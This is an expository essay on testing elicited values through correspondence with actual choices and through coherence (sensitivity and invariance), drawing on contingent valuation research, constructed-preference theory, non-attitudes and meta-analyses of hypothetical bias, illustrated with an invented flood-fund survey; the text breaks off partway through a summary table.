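# Correspondence and Coherence Tests for Elicited Values

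## Stated values and the two tests of them

Eliciting a value means asking a person what they want, or how much something matters to them, and recording the answer. Economists do this when they ask households what a cleaner river would be worth to them, and doctors do it when they ask a patient to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. AI developers do it on a large scale when they show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model that predicts which response people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

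Researchers can use two tests to check how far to trust the values people state, and an answer can pass either test and fail the other. In a correspondence test, a researcher measures the value under conditions like those in which people act on it, then checks whether the answer predicts the act. In a coherence test, the researcher compares answers with one another to see whether they change when something relevant changes and stay the same when nothing relevant does.

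### Asking people and watching them

*(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research*, an article about deciding on other people's behalf whether they take part in research, notes that writers often use "values" and "preferences" interchangeably. It reserves "values" for general attitudes, such as an aversion to risk, and "preferences" for rankings of the features of particular options, such as a wish to avoid one drug's side effects. The term "elicited value" covers both, as long as the person is answering someone else's question.

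A stated preference is one that a person gives in a survey, an interview or a hypothetical choice, while a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice whose consequences the chooser bears. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, distinguish the two by data source, with revealed preferences coming from actual markets and stated ones from surveys. Someone who pays $300 for flood insurance reveals that the policy is worth at least $300 to them, while someone who tells an interviewer that they would pay $300 states it. The word "revealed" is slightly too strong, because the observer still has to make assumptions about which policies the buyer knew of and how likely they thought a flood was.

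Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about which kind of evidence to collect. According to the summary of *Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume from a symposium that the economist Daniel McFadden organised at Berkeley, most economists inferred preferences from choices and rejected asking people about them, while psychologists relied mainly on asking. But some goods have no market where economists can observe choices. For these, economists developed contingent valuation, a survey method in which they ask people what they would pay for the good. The answer is called willingness to pay, the most money a person says they would give up to obtain the good. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* (2016) credits the first application to Davis, who in 1963 used questionnaires to value recreational hunting in the Maine woods. Researchers now seldom ask for a sum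 outright. In the examples that Johnston and colleagues (2017) give, respondents say whether they would vote for a proposed change at a specified cost, or choose among alternatives that differ in several features.

Fischhoff's *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (2006) divides any valuation into four tasks. Somebody has to specify the question. The respondent then has to understand its terms, articulate a value for that specific question from more general basic values, and express the value publicly, for instance as a sum of money. Problems can arise at each step. A respondent's construal, or understanding, of the question may include details they supplied themselves. The value may also be a constructed preference, meaning one the person works out while answering. People must often construct preferences this way, according to Fischhoff's *Constructing Preferences From Labile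 Values* (2012).

### Why nobody can mark the answer

A resident's belief that the river will crest at four metres tomorrow can be checked against a gauge, but there is no such check on her statement that she cares more about the riverside houses than about the park. In a review essay summarised in The Practice's *Decision Science* (2022), Baruch Fischhoff and Stephen Broomell, two decision scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, write that their field "has no accuracy criterion for preferences", because people can prefer whatever they want. For judgements about what will happen, they allow two standards, accuracy and consistency.

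Facts still bear on values. The resident may refuse to give to a flood fund because she wrongly believes the state compensates every victim, and she may change her answer once corrected. But her mistake was about compensation, not about what she wants. Economists face the same obstacle when they measure values in money. A person's true willingness to pay is the exact amount at which they would not mind whether the purchase went through, and no instrument records that indifference, because it is a state of mind.

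Researchers can test stated values for consistency even where they cannot test them for accuracy. In *Value Awareness*, a paper on decisions about end-of-life care, Fischhoff and Barnato (2019) describe rational choice as having orderly preferences. The axioms of utility theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, supply the "coherence criteria" that define order. The best-known axiom is transitivity, under which a patient who prefers treatment A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Fischhoff and Barnato distinguish inconsistent preferences, which contradict one another, from incomplete preferences, which are those of a person who does not know what to say. A consistency check can miss incomplete preferences because people often answer even when they have no view on the question. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

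However, consistency alone is a weak standard. A person could give perfectly consistent answers that have no bearing on anything they do, which is why a second test checks the answers against something outside them.

### Hammond's two criteria

The names of the tests go back to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who used them for judgements of fact. In *Human Judgment and Social Policy* (1996), quoted at length in Dunwoody's *Introduction to the special issue* (2009), Hammond sorted researchers by what they counted as good judgement. Correspondence researchers care about empirical accuracy, however the judge arrived at the answer. A forecaster who is right about the rain passes, even if she cannot explain her method. Coherence researchers care about internal consistency and conformity to a formal model such as probability theory, whether or not the judgement is accurate.

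The terms "correspondence" and "coherence" come from philosophical theories of truth. In a correspondence theory, a belief is true if it fits the facts. In a coherence theory, it is true if it fits the rest of a consistent system of beliefs. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, borrows an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron to show that a judgment can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose someone says that a coin has a 0.90 chance of heads and a 0.10 chance of tails. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 1, but they don't match the coin's actual chances.

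Hammond's larger claim was that the choice of criterion decides whether people look competent, and research on base rates (how common something is before one looks at the particular case) supports this fairly well. In a 1973 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read descriptions of people and estimated how likely each was to be an engineer or a lawyer. Changing the stated share of engineers in the group barely changed the estimates, which clearly fails the standard of probability theory. Dunwoody and two colleagues later had participants earn points by predicting events in a simulated environment, where they learned the base rates through experience. Participants' predictions followed the base rate 69% of the time when relying on it earned 10% more, and 26% of the time when it earned 10% less. By the standard of successful prediction, they used base rates sensibly.

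The two criteria need some adjustment to apply to values rather than judgements, and no single text seems to have settled how. Shaffer and Hulsey (2009) came close in *Are patient decision aids effective?*. Patient decision aids are materials that explain treatments and help patients work out what matters to them when no treatment is best for everybody. Shaffer and Hulsey count it as coherence when patients choose treatments that fit their stated values, and as correspondence when patients live longer, function better or report a better quality of life. Patients who used the aids made choices that fitted their values better, but only seven of 35 randomised trials measured health outcomes, and five of those seven found no significant difference.

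Their classification makes sense for judging a decision aid but is less suited to judging an elicited value, because good health after surgery does not show that the patient reported her values correctly beforehand. The surgeon's skill may explain the result. The closer analogue of Hammond's external fact is what the person goes on to do, which is separate from her answers as the weather is separate from forecasts. Bilovich (2018), in *Beyond Introspection*, already uses "correspondence" in a similar way, for the agreement between preferences that researchers elicit directly and those they elicit indirectly.

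### What each test requires

In the correspondence test, the researcher first matches the conditions of measurement to the conditions of action, and only then checks whether the stated value predicts the action. Suppose residents state on an anonymous web form what they would give to a flood fund, but a neighbour makes the real appeal on the doorstep. If they give more at the door than they stated on the form, the neighbour may account for the whole difference, and the form may have measured quite accurately what they would give unobserved. A fair comparison holds constant what is on offer, how and when people pay, what they know and who is watching. It also needs similar consequentiality, which is the respondent's belief that the answer may affect what happens. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values and value-expressive behavioral intentions*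 reviews earlier research that gives a reason why conditions matter: people under financial, institutional or time pressure may set aside values that are important to them, and on one view values are stable only across similar settings.

A researcher checking the prediction must also choose whether to test it for the group or for each member. If half the residents say they would give $40 but give nothing, while the other half say they would give nothing but give $40, the average answer is exactly right even though every individual answer is wrong. Testing individuals requires comparing each person's answer with what that person later does. But asking the question may itself change what people do, which Fischhoff and Barnato call reactive measurement. Randomly assigning people to either the survey or the real choice avoids this problem but tests only averages.

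The coherence test also has two parts, sensitivity and invariance. Sensitivity requires that answers change with relevant differences. For example, people should normally say a fund is worth more if it would rebuild a thousand homes instead of a hundred. Invariance requires that answers stay the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options or the method of asking. *Trust me; I know what I am doing* gives an example from health economics, in which a person chooses surgery over physiotherapy when offered the two directly but says they would pay more for physiotherapy. Both answers are supposed to show how the person ranks the two treatments, so they cannot both be right.

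A person who answers differently next year may have changed their mind. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* dealt with this by asking about life values, which people typically revise over years, and by repeating the questions only minutes later with altered descriptions. A different answer after so short a time is hard to explain as a change of mind.

Neither half of the coherence test, invariance or sensitivity, is much use alone. A respondent who answers "$20" to every question will pass any invariance check but fail a sensitivity check. However, a sensitivity check requires the researcher to decide beforehand which differences are relevant, and respondents may reasonably disagree.

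### The economists' names for the same checks

Economists who run stated-preference surveys have their own terms, borrowed from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* defines the three usual ones, including criterion validity. A measure has criterion validity if it agrees with another measure that researchers accept as a legitimate standard. In contingent valuation, that standard is the amount people pay when the payment is real. Criterion validity is the prediction part of the correspondence test. Failures of criterion validity usually take the form of hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay.

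Convergent validity means that the stated figure agrees with an estimate from a revealed-preference method, such as the travel-cost method, in which economists infer the value of a lake or forest from what visitors spend to get there. It is a form of correspondence because it compares the stated figure with conduct, but it is weaker evidence because the travel-cost figure is also an estimate, and both could err in the same direction. Comparing two survey methods instead tests invariance.

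Construct validity means that the measure behaves as theory predicts. Willingness to pay should rise with the size of the improvement (sensitivity), and two equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking (invariance). Theory also predicts that richer people will pay more. That prediction compares people rather than questions, so construct validity is somewhat broader than coherence. None of the three terms covers the matching of conditions. The closest psychometric term for that is content validity, which refers to whether the procedures suit what they are meant to measure.

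### One flood survey, four results

An invented case shows how the tests combine. A city plans an appeal for a fund to repair homes after a flood. Its researchers randomly divide residents into four large groups. Two groups answer a survey on what they would give, one for a fund to repair 100 homes and the other for 1,000. The other two receive a real appeal, again for 100 or 1,000 homes, with the same wording, means of payment and privacy as the survey. Within the survey groups, half the residents answer a question about a park first. Suppose that this order makes no difference, so that coherence depends on how the answers vary with the number of homes, and that a gap of a dollar is noise. In each cell below, the first sum is the average for 100 homes and the second is for 1,000.

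| | Passes the coherence test | Fails the coherence test |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the correspondence test** | Stated: $20, $35. Given: $19, $34 | Stated: $20, $20. Given: $19, $20 |
| **Fails the correspondence test** | Stated: $20, $35. Given: $4, $7 | Stated: $20, $20. Given: $4, $7 |

The top left is the result survey designers hope for. In the bottom right, the survey fails both tests. Residents do care about the number of homes when their own money is at stake, but the researchers could not have learned this from what residents said.

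In the top right, residents say they would give $20 whatever the size of the fund, and they do give about that much. A treasurer can use these answers to predict how much the appeal will raise, but a council can't use them to learn how much more the larger scheme is worth to its citizens. Some residents may have a rule of giving $20 to any decent cause. Their answers would then report that rule accurately but still be a poor measure of what 900 additional homes are worth.

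The bottom-left cell shows the reverse case. Residents overstate their gifts fivefold, so the treasurer's budget will be badly wrong. But they overstate both gifts by the same factor, so the council could correctly conclude that people will give 1.75 times as much for the larger scheme. The treasurer could even correct the figures by dividing by five, if there were reason to expect the same factor next time. Such consistency does not guarantee that people have firm underlying values, since they can also build consistent answers on an arbitrary starting figure. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) discusses this under the name "coherent arbitrariness".

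So neither test of stated values implies the other. Coherent beliefs about the world can be false, but Dunwoody points out that if nature contains no contradictions, beliefs that fully matched it would also be coherent. This argument does not carry over to values, because a stated value has to match human conduct, which can be inconsistent. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* recounts a 1984 experiment in which Jack Knetsch and J. A. Sinden showed this inconsistency with lottery tickets and real money. Half of their participants could pay $2 to keep a ticket, and 50% of them paid. The other half already had a free ticket and could sell it for $2, and 76% refused. Since the groups were random, about the same share of each should have valued the ticket above $2. A survey that predicted both results perfectly would pass the correspondence test but fail on invariance.

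Economists disagree about what to do in such a case. Jerry Hausman takes such gaps in surveys as a sign that the answers do not reflect stable preferences. Alan Randall argued in 1998 that researchers should test stated preferences against actual choices, not against a theory of ideal ones. *Behavioral Anomalies* goes further and treats the anomalies that surveys share with actual choices as a strength of the surveys. That seems right as a defence of surveys as forecasts, but it is less useful to a council that wants a single figure for what something is worth to people, because the lottery players' real choices imply two different figures.

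## What an answer about values reports

The dispute over Knetsch and Sinden's lottery tickets depends partly on whether each participant already had a definite value for the ticket before receiving an offer. If they did, at least one of the buying and selling figures is misleading. If they worked out a value only when the offer came, the difference between the figures is not very surprising.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with a story about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler match each umpire to a view of values. In the first view, values are like body temperature, which people have whether or not they read it correctly. In the second, people know their values directly, as they know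 the multiplication table. In the third, people create their values as they answer. Slovic, a psychologist, holds the third view, while economists have mostly held one of the first two.

The umpire story leaves out two positions that matter for testing elicited values. Baruch Fischhoff argues that people hold some general values but have to derive most specific ones from them. The political scientist Philip Converse argued that people sometimes answer without having a view.

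### Stable preferences, imperfectly reported

Standard economic theory assumes that each person has a ranking of everything they might have. According to *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of the assumptions behind preference surveys, the theory takes this ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Continuity means, roughly, that a tiny change in an option cannot move it far up or down the ranking. Continuity allows economists to express values in money. If a resident would give up $1 for the flood fund but not $1,000, she must be indifferent at some sum in between.

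An answer to a survey is then a measurement of something that was there beforehand. One can write it as

$$A = v + b + e$$

where $A$ is the sum the resident states, $v$ is what the fund is really worth to her, $b$ is any systematic distortion and $e$ is random error. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large sample, but systematic distortions do not. Some of these come from strategy. A resident who expects the city to bill her for the sum she names has a reason to name a low one, while a resident who expects to pay nothing may name a high one to get the fund approved. Economists have a theory of when respondents do best by answering truthfully, and they design surveys accordingly.

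There is a good deal to be said for this view. Inconsistent answers do not prove that nothing stable lies behind them, any more than a shaky bathroom scale proves that people have no weight. The theory is also economical. Slovic reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's explanation of why economists were slow to give it up: it is a single systematic theory of how people choose that doubles as a theory of how rational people should choose, and psychologists offered only narrower and more complicated ones in exchange. (Hausman thought that the economists' resistance had become dogmatic all the same.)

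Defenders of stable preferences can also cite market experiments. Some well-known inconsistencies between people's choices and the prices they stated disappeared when experimenters put participants in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have had stable preferences and needed practice in expressing them, or losing money may have taught them to be consistent, whatever they wanted at the start. The result does little to show which explanation is right.

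Another motive is practical, since a government that wants to weigh a wetland against a road needs some number for the wetland. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, lists contingent valuation studies of wetlands, water quality, groundwater and forest wildlife, and the figures from such studies can matter in disputes over environmental damage. But the government's need for a number does not show that citizens have one in mind.

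Some economists avoid any claim about minds. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes a strictly behaviourist version of the theory, which equates preferences with choices. The estimated value function is then just a regularity that helps predict choices, like a formula that predicts how a leaf will fall. A company can use such a function to forecast which features will sell a fitness app without asking whether its customers have a ranking in their heads, because, as with the treasurer's budget, only the forecast matters.

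Walasek and Brown (2023) attack a different part of the theory, the usual assumption in models of choice that people can compare any two options in a common currency such as utility. They suggest that there is no universal scale of value and that people compare options only by reference to a particular "covering value", which may reflect their current goals or state. A resident could compare the flood fund with a park as ways of helping her neighbours, or as ways of improving the city, and get different results. This is an objection more to the completeness of the ranking than to its stability, since someone might care about the same things all her life and still have no fixed rate for trading one for another.

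### Preferences built while answering

Slovic claims that people facing a hard choice construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". He applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environmental policies. He does not extend the claim to familiar preferences, such as whether someone likes coffee.

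Slovic's main argument rests on invariance, meaning that if a preference exists before the question, neither the description of the options nor the method of asking should alter it. He compares this to weighing. Two objects can be compared directly on a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same order. Choosing between two options resembles using the balance, and pricing each option resembles using the scale, but with preferences the two methods often give opposite orders. In experiments on preference reversal, for instance, many people chose one gamble but set a higher price on the other. Slovic adds that such a result gives no reason to treat the choice as the true preference and the price as the error.

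The discrepancies also run in a predictable direction. People give more weight to the sums of money when they name a price, and more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. Random error from carelessness would not by itself make the direction of the reversals depend on the method of asking. Slovic's explanation is that each method draws attention to different features of the options, and so to different reasons for preferring one of them.

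He lists several ways people put a preference together. They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, choose by the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or disregard small differences. Sometimes they add a new consideration in favour of an option they already lean towards. Someone torn between two jobs might decide that the shorter commute would also leave time for exercise, and no longer feel torn. The person's reasons are sincere, but a different question could have led them to different reasons.

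People may have stable preferences even when different methods elicit different answers, because the systematic distortion $b$ in the equation above may depend on the method. Pricing may push answers one way and choosing another, just as two thermometers with different faults give different readings of the same temperature. No single failure of invariance can therefore refute the existence of a true value $v$. But we can detect a thermometer's fault by checking it against one we trust, whereas for unfamiliar goods nobody has produced a method of asking that everyone accepts as undistorted. If no method can isolate $v$, it is not clear what assuming a true value adds.

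A constructed preference can still have value. Slovic quotes Gregory and colleagues, who want survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They favour structured methods that take respondents through the separate parts of a complex value. If there is no earlier value for an answer to match, its quality has to depend on the quality of the process that produced it, so whoever asks the question shares responsibility for the answer. Slovic illustrates this with the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent. Shared decision-making is usually pictured as the doctor supplying the facts and the patient supplying the preferences. If the patient forms those preferences during the consultation, the doctor is helping to form them and must take care not to dominate.

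### Memory as the material

Weber and Johnson argue in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* that people construct preferences through the same processes they use to remember anything else. When asked how much they want something, people search their memory for past reactions, features and associations. The preference is the result of this search, and it varies with how the search goes.

On this account, people search their memory with a series of queries, usually without noticing, and tend to collect good points and bad points separately. The task influences which they look for first. Someone asked to pick one of three CDs first looks for what she likes about each, while someone asked to reject one first looks for faults. A homeowner setting a selling price first thinks of her house's attractions, while a buyer may start with its drawbacks.

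The order matters because of interference, a well-established effect in which recalling one item makes competing items harder to recall. In Weber and Johnson's example, a person has almost remembered her new telephone number when a clerk reads out the old one, and she can then no longer recall the new one. Similarly, a person who has just listed the attractions of a house finds its faults harder to recall.

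Stephen Hoch tested this kind of effect in the 1980s by asking people for reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they would not, varying which question came first. People gave more reasons in reply to the first question, and those who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy. Interference fades quickly, so a delay between listing the reasons and making the prediction should remove the effect. When Hoch added a delay, the effect disappeared, and the reasons people gave last carried more weight. This is fairly strong evidence, because the theory predicts both when the effect should occur and when it should stop.

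Weber and Johnson also rely on priming, in which an earlier experience makes related ideas easier to recall. In a study by Naomi Mandel and Johnson, people who saw a background of blue sky and clouds on a shop's website were more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. The researchers had checked beforehand that the clouds brought comfort to mind. Priming studies from that period deserve some caution because other researchers later failed to reproduce several of them, including a famous one on walking speed that Weber and Johnson cite, but the account of interference does not depend on these studies.

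The structure of memory may affect willingness to pay in particular. Weber and Johnson observe that people can name the price of a can of Diet Coke within seconds but struggle to name something that costs $400. They suggest that memory organises goods into rich categories but does not do the same for sums of money. A resident considering giving $40 to the flood fund can easily think of flooded houses but may not think of anything else she could do with the money. If so, her answer leaves out part of what she would give up by donating. The evidence for this is still thin and comes mostly from introspection and pilot studies.

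Finally, searching memory changes it. Recalling something makes it easier to recall later and can alter what a person remembers. Weber and Johnson report studies in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised actual purchases by about a third over the following months. Such reactive measurement complicates correspondence tests on individuals.

Weber and Johnson think that a person's experience limits what a search of memory can find, so people do not start from nothing each time. Two questions may draw different samples from the same memories. Something stable could therefore underlie the answers, even if it is not a ranking.

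### Basic values and the work of deriving the rest

Fischhoff described this middle ground in a 1991 article in *American Psychologist*. He arranged the assumptions that researchers make about their respondents along a line. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning that they already know what they want on any question a researcher might ask. At the other end, they have only basic values, a few general ones from which they must infer anything more specific. In between, they have partial perspectives, which are stable views that cover only part of an issue.

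Suppose a resident believes in helping neighbours, in spending public money carefully, and in not rewarding people who build on flood plains. Nobody has asked her what a fund to repair 1,000 homes is worth. A question that mentions families in temporary housing may lead her to think mainly about helping neighbours, while one that mentions new building by the river may lead her to think mainly about not rewarding people who build there. Each answer would express values she holds, but not all of them.

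*(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* distinguishes values, which are stable and at least minimally consistent, from preferences, which people form as they gain information. The case for the distinction is that it explains both why people's outlooks seem so recognisable over the years and why their answers to particular questions shift so easily. According to Fischhoff and colleagues, the answers shift because people cannot know what they want in all possible situations.

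Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) provide some of the best evidence that people consider only part of what matters to them. In three studies, they asked participants to state their objectives for decisions with serious consequences. Participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as personally relevant, and considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of themselves. The researchers found the same pattern among managers making a strategic decision at a technology company. Showing people an objective may persuade them to adopt it, in which case the true number of omissions is smaller. Even so, an answer someone gives after thinking of half her objectives does not reliably show what she would say after thinking of all of them.

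It is less certain how stable and how general the basic values are. Goren, Schoen and colleagues, in *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and Public Opinion*, argue that two broad values guide Americans' opinions in all the main areas of policy: self-transcendence, or concern for others, and conservation, which here means attachment to tradition and order. Heath (2004), in *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*, holds instead that a person's ranking of values changes with the situation. This is less of a problem, on her account, for people who start with a clear ranking. If she is right, specific answers change partly because the values do, and not only because of the reasoning that starts from them.

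Fischhoff's 1991 article lists conditions under which a researcher can reasonably expect articulated values:

- The question is familiar, it matters to the person, and people have discussed it publicly without much controversy.
- The options have few consequences, and these are certain, easy to compare and of a kind the person has experienced.
- The person faces the question in a single role, or in roles that do not conflict, and has met the issue in several forms.
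- The issue stands apart from other issues, has a direct connection with action and comes in a familiar formulation.

A question about the price of a haircut meets nearly all of these conditions, while one about the flood fund meets very few. Similarly, according to the summary of a 1988 research award on Grantome, a database of grants, people may know their own values for familiar goods that they have often had to value, but they may care about a clean environment or their health without being able to make even simple trade-offs.

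Research suffers when investigators wrongly assume either that people have well-defined values or that they lack them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein discuss the first mistake, which is more common, in *Knowing What You Want* (1988). An investigator who makes it may confuse respondents, which adds random error, or hint at a "correct" answer, which adds systematic error. The investigator may also record opinions as clearer and more extreme than they are. People who then act on those answers may act against their own interests, or act when they should have waited.

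The opposite mistake is to assume that people have only basic values when they already have articulated ones. Offering them new perspectives can unsettle their views and distract them from stating those views precisely. An investigator can also be wrong to assume that people have partial perspectives. If respondents have articulated values, offering more perspectives distracts them. If they have only basic values, the investigator may expect further thought to resolve a conflict that it cannot resolve.

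The idea of derivation also qualifies the previous section's claim that nobody can mark an answer about values. If the resident infers her answer from more general values, she can infer it badly. She may forget something she cares about, and later say that her answer did not follow from her basic values.

### Answers with nothing behind them

Converse is more pessimistic about some respondents. In his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, he used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Party loyalty was much steadier, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the 1958 and 1960 interviews, while the correlations for policy issues were all below 0.5.

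People may change their minds in two years. Converse's more telling evidence came from a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers given four years apart agreed about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had been steadily changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that everyone has an opinion and that 35% switch sides, at random, in each two-year interval. After two years, 65% are on their original side. After four years, the figure is the share who never switched plus the share who switched twice, or $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$. Now suppose instead that a share $s$ of people hold a fixed opinion and the rest choose a side by tossing a coin each time. Agreement between any two interviews is

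$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

however far apart they are. Agreement of 65% then means that 30% of people have a fixed opinion and 70% are guessing. Converse concluded that answers to the power and housing question fitted this second pattern closely. Most of them, in his view, were non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions might be at fault. A vague question can get different answers from someone whose opinion has not changed, because she interprets it differently from one interview to the next. In a simple model of measurement, the correlation between answers in two interviews equals the reliability of the question multiplied by the stability of the opinion. If opinions are perfectly stable and reliability is 0.3, answers from any two interviews correlate at 0.3, however far apart the interviews are. Stable opinions and poor questions would therefore produce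 the same pattern that Converse took as a sign of guessing.

Achen used the three interviews to estimate reliability and stability separately, and found opinions far more stable than the raw answers suggested. If people without opinions were causing the erratic answers, the errors should have been concentrated among respondents with little education or interest in politics, but these characteristics explained little of the variation in error between respondents. This considerably weakens Converse's interpretation but does not rule it out, because a statistical model treats both guesses and misread questions as measurement error. Unreliable questions probably explain much of the instability, but some of the unstable answers are still likely to be non-attitudes.

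In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed another explanation, that most people hold considerations both for and against a position on a political issue and answer from whichever come to mind. This is close to Weber and Johnson's account of memory. Someone who wavers in this way is not guessing, although her answers over several interviews could look much like guesses.

Stable totals do not settle the question either. Dias, in a working paper on the stability of policy opinions, notes that the share of citizens who support a policy is usually steadier than the opinions of individuals. But totals also stay steady when many people answer at random. If 30% of people have fixed opinions and split 60 to 40 in favour, and the other 70% guess, then about 53% will support the policy in every survey. That total understates the 60% support among people with fixed opinions.

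Stability also does not prove that an opinion rests on a deeper value. Dias collects passages in which political scientists suggest that it does. In one of them, Jon Krosnick calls a link with core values only a "likely reason" for the stability of important attitudes. A person could instead repeat an answer because she remembers giving it.

### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations about the two tests, and they disagree most about what a failure would mean.

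| View | Does the answer predict the act? | Sensitivity | Invariance | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable preferences** | Yes, if conditions match and respondents have no reason to misreport | Answers follow relevant differences, apart from error | Holds, apart from error | The question was poor or gave people a reason to answer strategically |
| **Constructed preferences** | Yes, if the act prompts people to construct the preference in the same way | Depends on whether the task makes the difference easy to use | Fails in predictable directions for complex or unfamiliar options | Different methods produced different preferences |
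| **Basic values and partial perspectives** | Yes, if the question and the act bring the same values to mind | Limited to differences that bear on the values the person has considered | Holds for familiar, simple issues and fails for others | The person has not finished working out what the basic values imply |
| **Non-attitudes** | No better than chance for the individual | None | Averages may hold steady while individuals change their answers | There was no value to measure |

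The two sides disagree about why matching a survey's conditions to those of the act improves prediction. Those who believe preferences are stable think it removes distortions from the measurement, while those who believe people construct their preferences think it makes the survey and the act prompt the same reasoning. These explanations lead to different predictions when people have to act in several settings. Stable preferences should show up in all of them once researchers have allowed for differences in price and information, while constructed ones may change with each setting.

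If residents' answers do not vary with the size of the flood fund, this insensitivity counts against the view that residents have complete and precise rankings. It counts less against Fischhoff's view, since a resident may be answering from a general wish to help, which does not by itself specify how much more 1,000 homes are worth than 100. If the answers are non-attitudes, they should also fail to respond to obvious differences, such as whether the fund repairs homes or demolishes them.

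Researchers can distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences by testing for invariance, provided that they look at individuals as well as averages. People who guess will contradict themselves even when asked the same question twice. People who construct an answer should be fairly consistent when the question and circumstances stay the same, but their answers should shift in a particular direction when the method changes.

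It is harder to tell a constructed preference from a partial perspective, because in both cases the resident's answers should change with the wording of the question. The difference should appear when she sees both versions and has time to think. If she has basic values that bear on the fund, her two answers should move closer together as she takes more of those values into account. If her answers come mostly from the method of asking, the price she names may still conflict with the price her choices imply, even after someone points out the conflict.

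The same person can fit a different row of the table for each question. A resident may have a precise and stable idea of what she would pay in rent, construct a figure for the flood fund, and guess when asked about zoning rules. A researcher therefore has to ask which row fits each question for the respondents being studied, and a result from one kind of question is weak evidence about another.

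## Whether stated values predict choices with real consequences

People's answers should predict what they do when the question matches the act, unless they are guessing. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein described any act by four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. If a resident gives $20 to the flood fund while talking to a neighbour on her doorstep in March, the action is giving money, the target is the fund, the context is the conversation with the neighbour, and the time is March. According to Ajzen and Fishbein, a stated attitude predicts an act best when it matches the act on all four elements. A question about how she feels towards flood victims leaves out the action, the context and the time, so her answer may poorly predict whether she will give.

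Ajzen and Fishbein sorted 142 published comparisons of attitudes with behaviour by how well the two measures matched in action and target. Of the 27 poorly matched comparisons, 26 showed no significant relation. All 26 comparisons with a close match and sound measures showed correlations of at least 0.4. They did the sorting themselves and could see the results as they did it, which may have made the division look cleaner than it is.

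In 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked 244 women several questions, each more specific than the last. The women's attitude to birth control in general correlated at 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years. Their attitude to the pill correlated at 0.32, their attitude to using it at 0.53, and their attitude to using it during those two years at 0.57. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking about the pill and its use, and specifying the two-year period added little.

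Many values are general, so testing them on one specific act is unfair. In 1976 Russell Weigel and Lee Newman measured people's concern for the environment and then gave them 14 opportunities to act on it, such as signing a petition or joining a litter pick-up. The correlation between concern and a single act averaged about 0.3, but the correlation with an index of all 14 was 0.62. A single act depends on many other things, such as whether the person was free that Saturday, and their effects tend to cancel out over a range of acts.

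### How much people overstate

Economists usually try to keep all four elements the same and change only whether people have to pay. They measure hypothetical bias as a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{mean stated payment}}{\text{mean actual payment}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no bias. In the invented flood survey, where residents stated $20 and gave $4, the ratio is 5.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, collected 83 ratios of stated to actual willingness to pay from 28 studies. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, with a median of 1.35 and a mean of 2.60. The common belief that people overstate by a factor of two or three fits the mean, but a few extreme results raise the mean, and the typical result is much lower.

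Some extreme ratios also come from measuring hypothetical and actual values with different methods. Murphy and colleagues re-examined the data behind an earlier meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet and found that one study had used an auction for actual values and an open question for hypothetical ones. Its ratios therefore combined the effect of real money with the effect of changing the method. Two of them were at least 17 times the average of the other ratios for selling prices, and they accounted for List and Gallet's finding that sellers are more biased than buyers. Murphy and colleagues accepted only studies that used the same method for both values.

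Later meta-analyses drew on more studies. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) covered products that people buy for themselves. Kanya and colleagues (2019) reviewed contingent valuation studies and separated those that compared sums of money from those that compared the percentage of people willing to buy. The most recent meta-analysis, by Atozou and colleagues (2020), appeared earlier as a working paper titled *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*.

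| Meta-analysis | Sample | Typical ratio | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 ratios from 28 studies | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 | 0.76 to 25.08 |
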